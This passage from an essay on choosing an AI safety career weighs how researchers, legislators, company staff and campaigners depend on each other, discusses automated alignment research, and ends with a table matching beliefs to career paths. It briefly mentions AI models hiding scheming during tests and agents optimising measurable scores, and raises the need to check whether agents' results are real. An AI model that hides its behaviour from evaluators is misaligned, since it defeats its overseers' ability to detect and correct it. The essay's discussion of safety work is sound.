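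Investigators, legislators, company staff and campaigners each achieve much less without the others. This is a reason to join whichever group is weakest, even if another has more prestige.

The same groups can also hinder each other. An employee who wants a release delayed needs her managers' trust, and so does an evaluator who wants to see an unreleased model. When a campaigner calls those managers reckless, they may become warier of everyone who shares the campaigner's fears. Respected safety staff can also make campaigners' work harder, because their presence makes it easier for the company to dismiss its critics.

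CeSIA's head describes a similar conflict in policy work. About ten civil society groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA argued for naming the dangers, hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission. The vague version may have been more likely to win a first meeting, but if every group is vague, officials never learn which dangers the groups are worried about.

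Funders take sides in this conflict. Manifund reports that the company running the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. This may protect the trust that other grantees need, but it could also make campaigners timid.

The paths also compete for people. Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of frontier companies could do more good by starting their own projects, and its Project Tailwind offers founders between $200,000 and more than $200 million. When a safety researcher takes the offer, their company loses someone who could object from inside.

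### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the work that a new safety researcher would have done. People at the February summit disagreed about how far to rely on this. Some thought automated alignment research could work, while others questioned whether it was more than building a superintelligence and hoping it goes well.

An AI agent can check for itself whether a change has improved a test score, but whether a problem was worth studying is much harder to check, and experts often disagree. A review of the field's hiring needs in spring 2026 found that AI was already shifting demand towards senior researchers, and concluded that organisations would probably need fewer junior ones.

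Suppose a researcher spends four days a week running experiments and one day deciding which to run. If agents take over the experiments, her skill at running them becomes less valuable. Her judgement becomes more valuable, because she can direct five times as many projects and a bad decision about what to study can waste five times as much work.

A person adds little by working on a failure that can already be measured well, because AI agents can try thousands of ways to improve the score. People can add more by finding ways to measure failures that have no score yet, such as scheming that a model hides during tests, and by checking whether the agents' results are real. This is harder for newcomers, because the work takes judgement that researchers have usually developed by running experiments for years.

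Automation also makes computing power more important, which favours people inside frontier companies and well-funded groups outside them. It probably raises the relative value of policy work and advocacy, since a legislator's trust is hard to measure and slow to win. Models may also get better at judging research, so anyone building a career on that skill should be ready to change plans.

### From beliefs to a path

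The table lists the path that seems to have the strongest case for each combination of beliefs. It leaves out founding another frontier company because a newcomer is unlikely to win the race and could make it more dangerous, and closing down later wouldn't undo that.

Personal skill can matter more than how the paths compare in the table. A gifted lawyer who would be a mediocre engineer should probably work on laws, even if a company job looks better in the table. Someone who can't decide between two paths has a good reason to try the one that is easier to leave.

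| Alignment | Time | Governments | Path | Useful skills | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | Little | Unable to act | Safety work inside a frontier company | Machine learning, security, willingness to object | Easy at first, harder as pay and friendships grow; the company keeps any advance in capabilities |
| Tractable | Little | Able to act | Testing models for a government institute or outside evaluator | Experimental skill, clear writing | Easy; the experience is useful on every path |
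| Tractable | Much | Unable to act | Outside research on methods that any company can adopt | Research judgement, supervising others | Easy |
| Tractable | Much | Able to act | Drafting and enforcing laws | Law, technical knowledge, patience | Moderate; contacts may not transfer to another country or party |
| Hard | Little | Unable to act | Nothing looks promising; securing models against theft, or campaigning in case governments change | Security or organising | Easy for security, harder for campaigning |
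| Hard | Little | Able to act | Advocacy for a halt, in public and with legislators | Persuasion, organising | Harder; companies and officials may remember public attacks |
| Hard | Much | Unable to act | Alignment theory, or building campaign groups for a later opportunity | Mathematics or management | Moderate; theory can take years to show results |
| Hard | Much | Able to act | Treaties and the equipment to verify them | Hardware engineering, diplomacy | Moderate; the skills are specialised but scarce |
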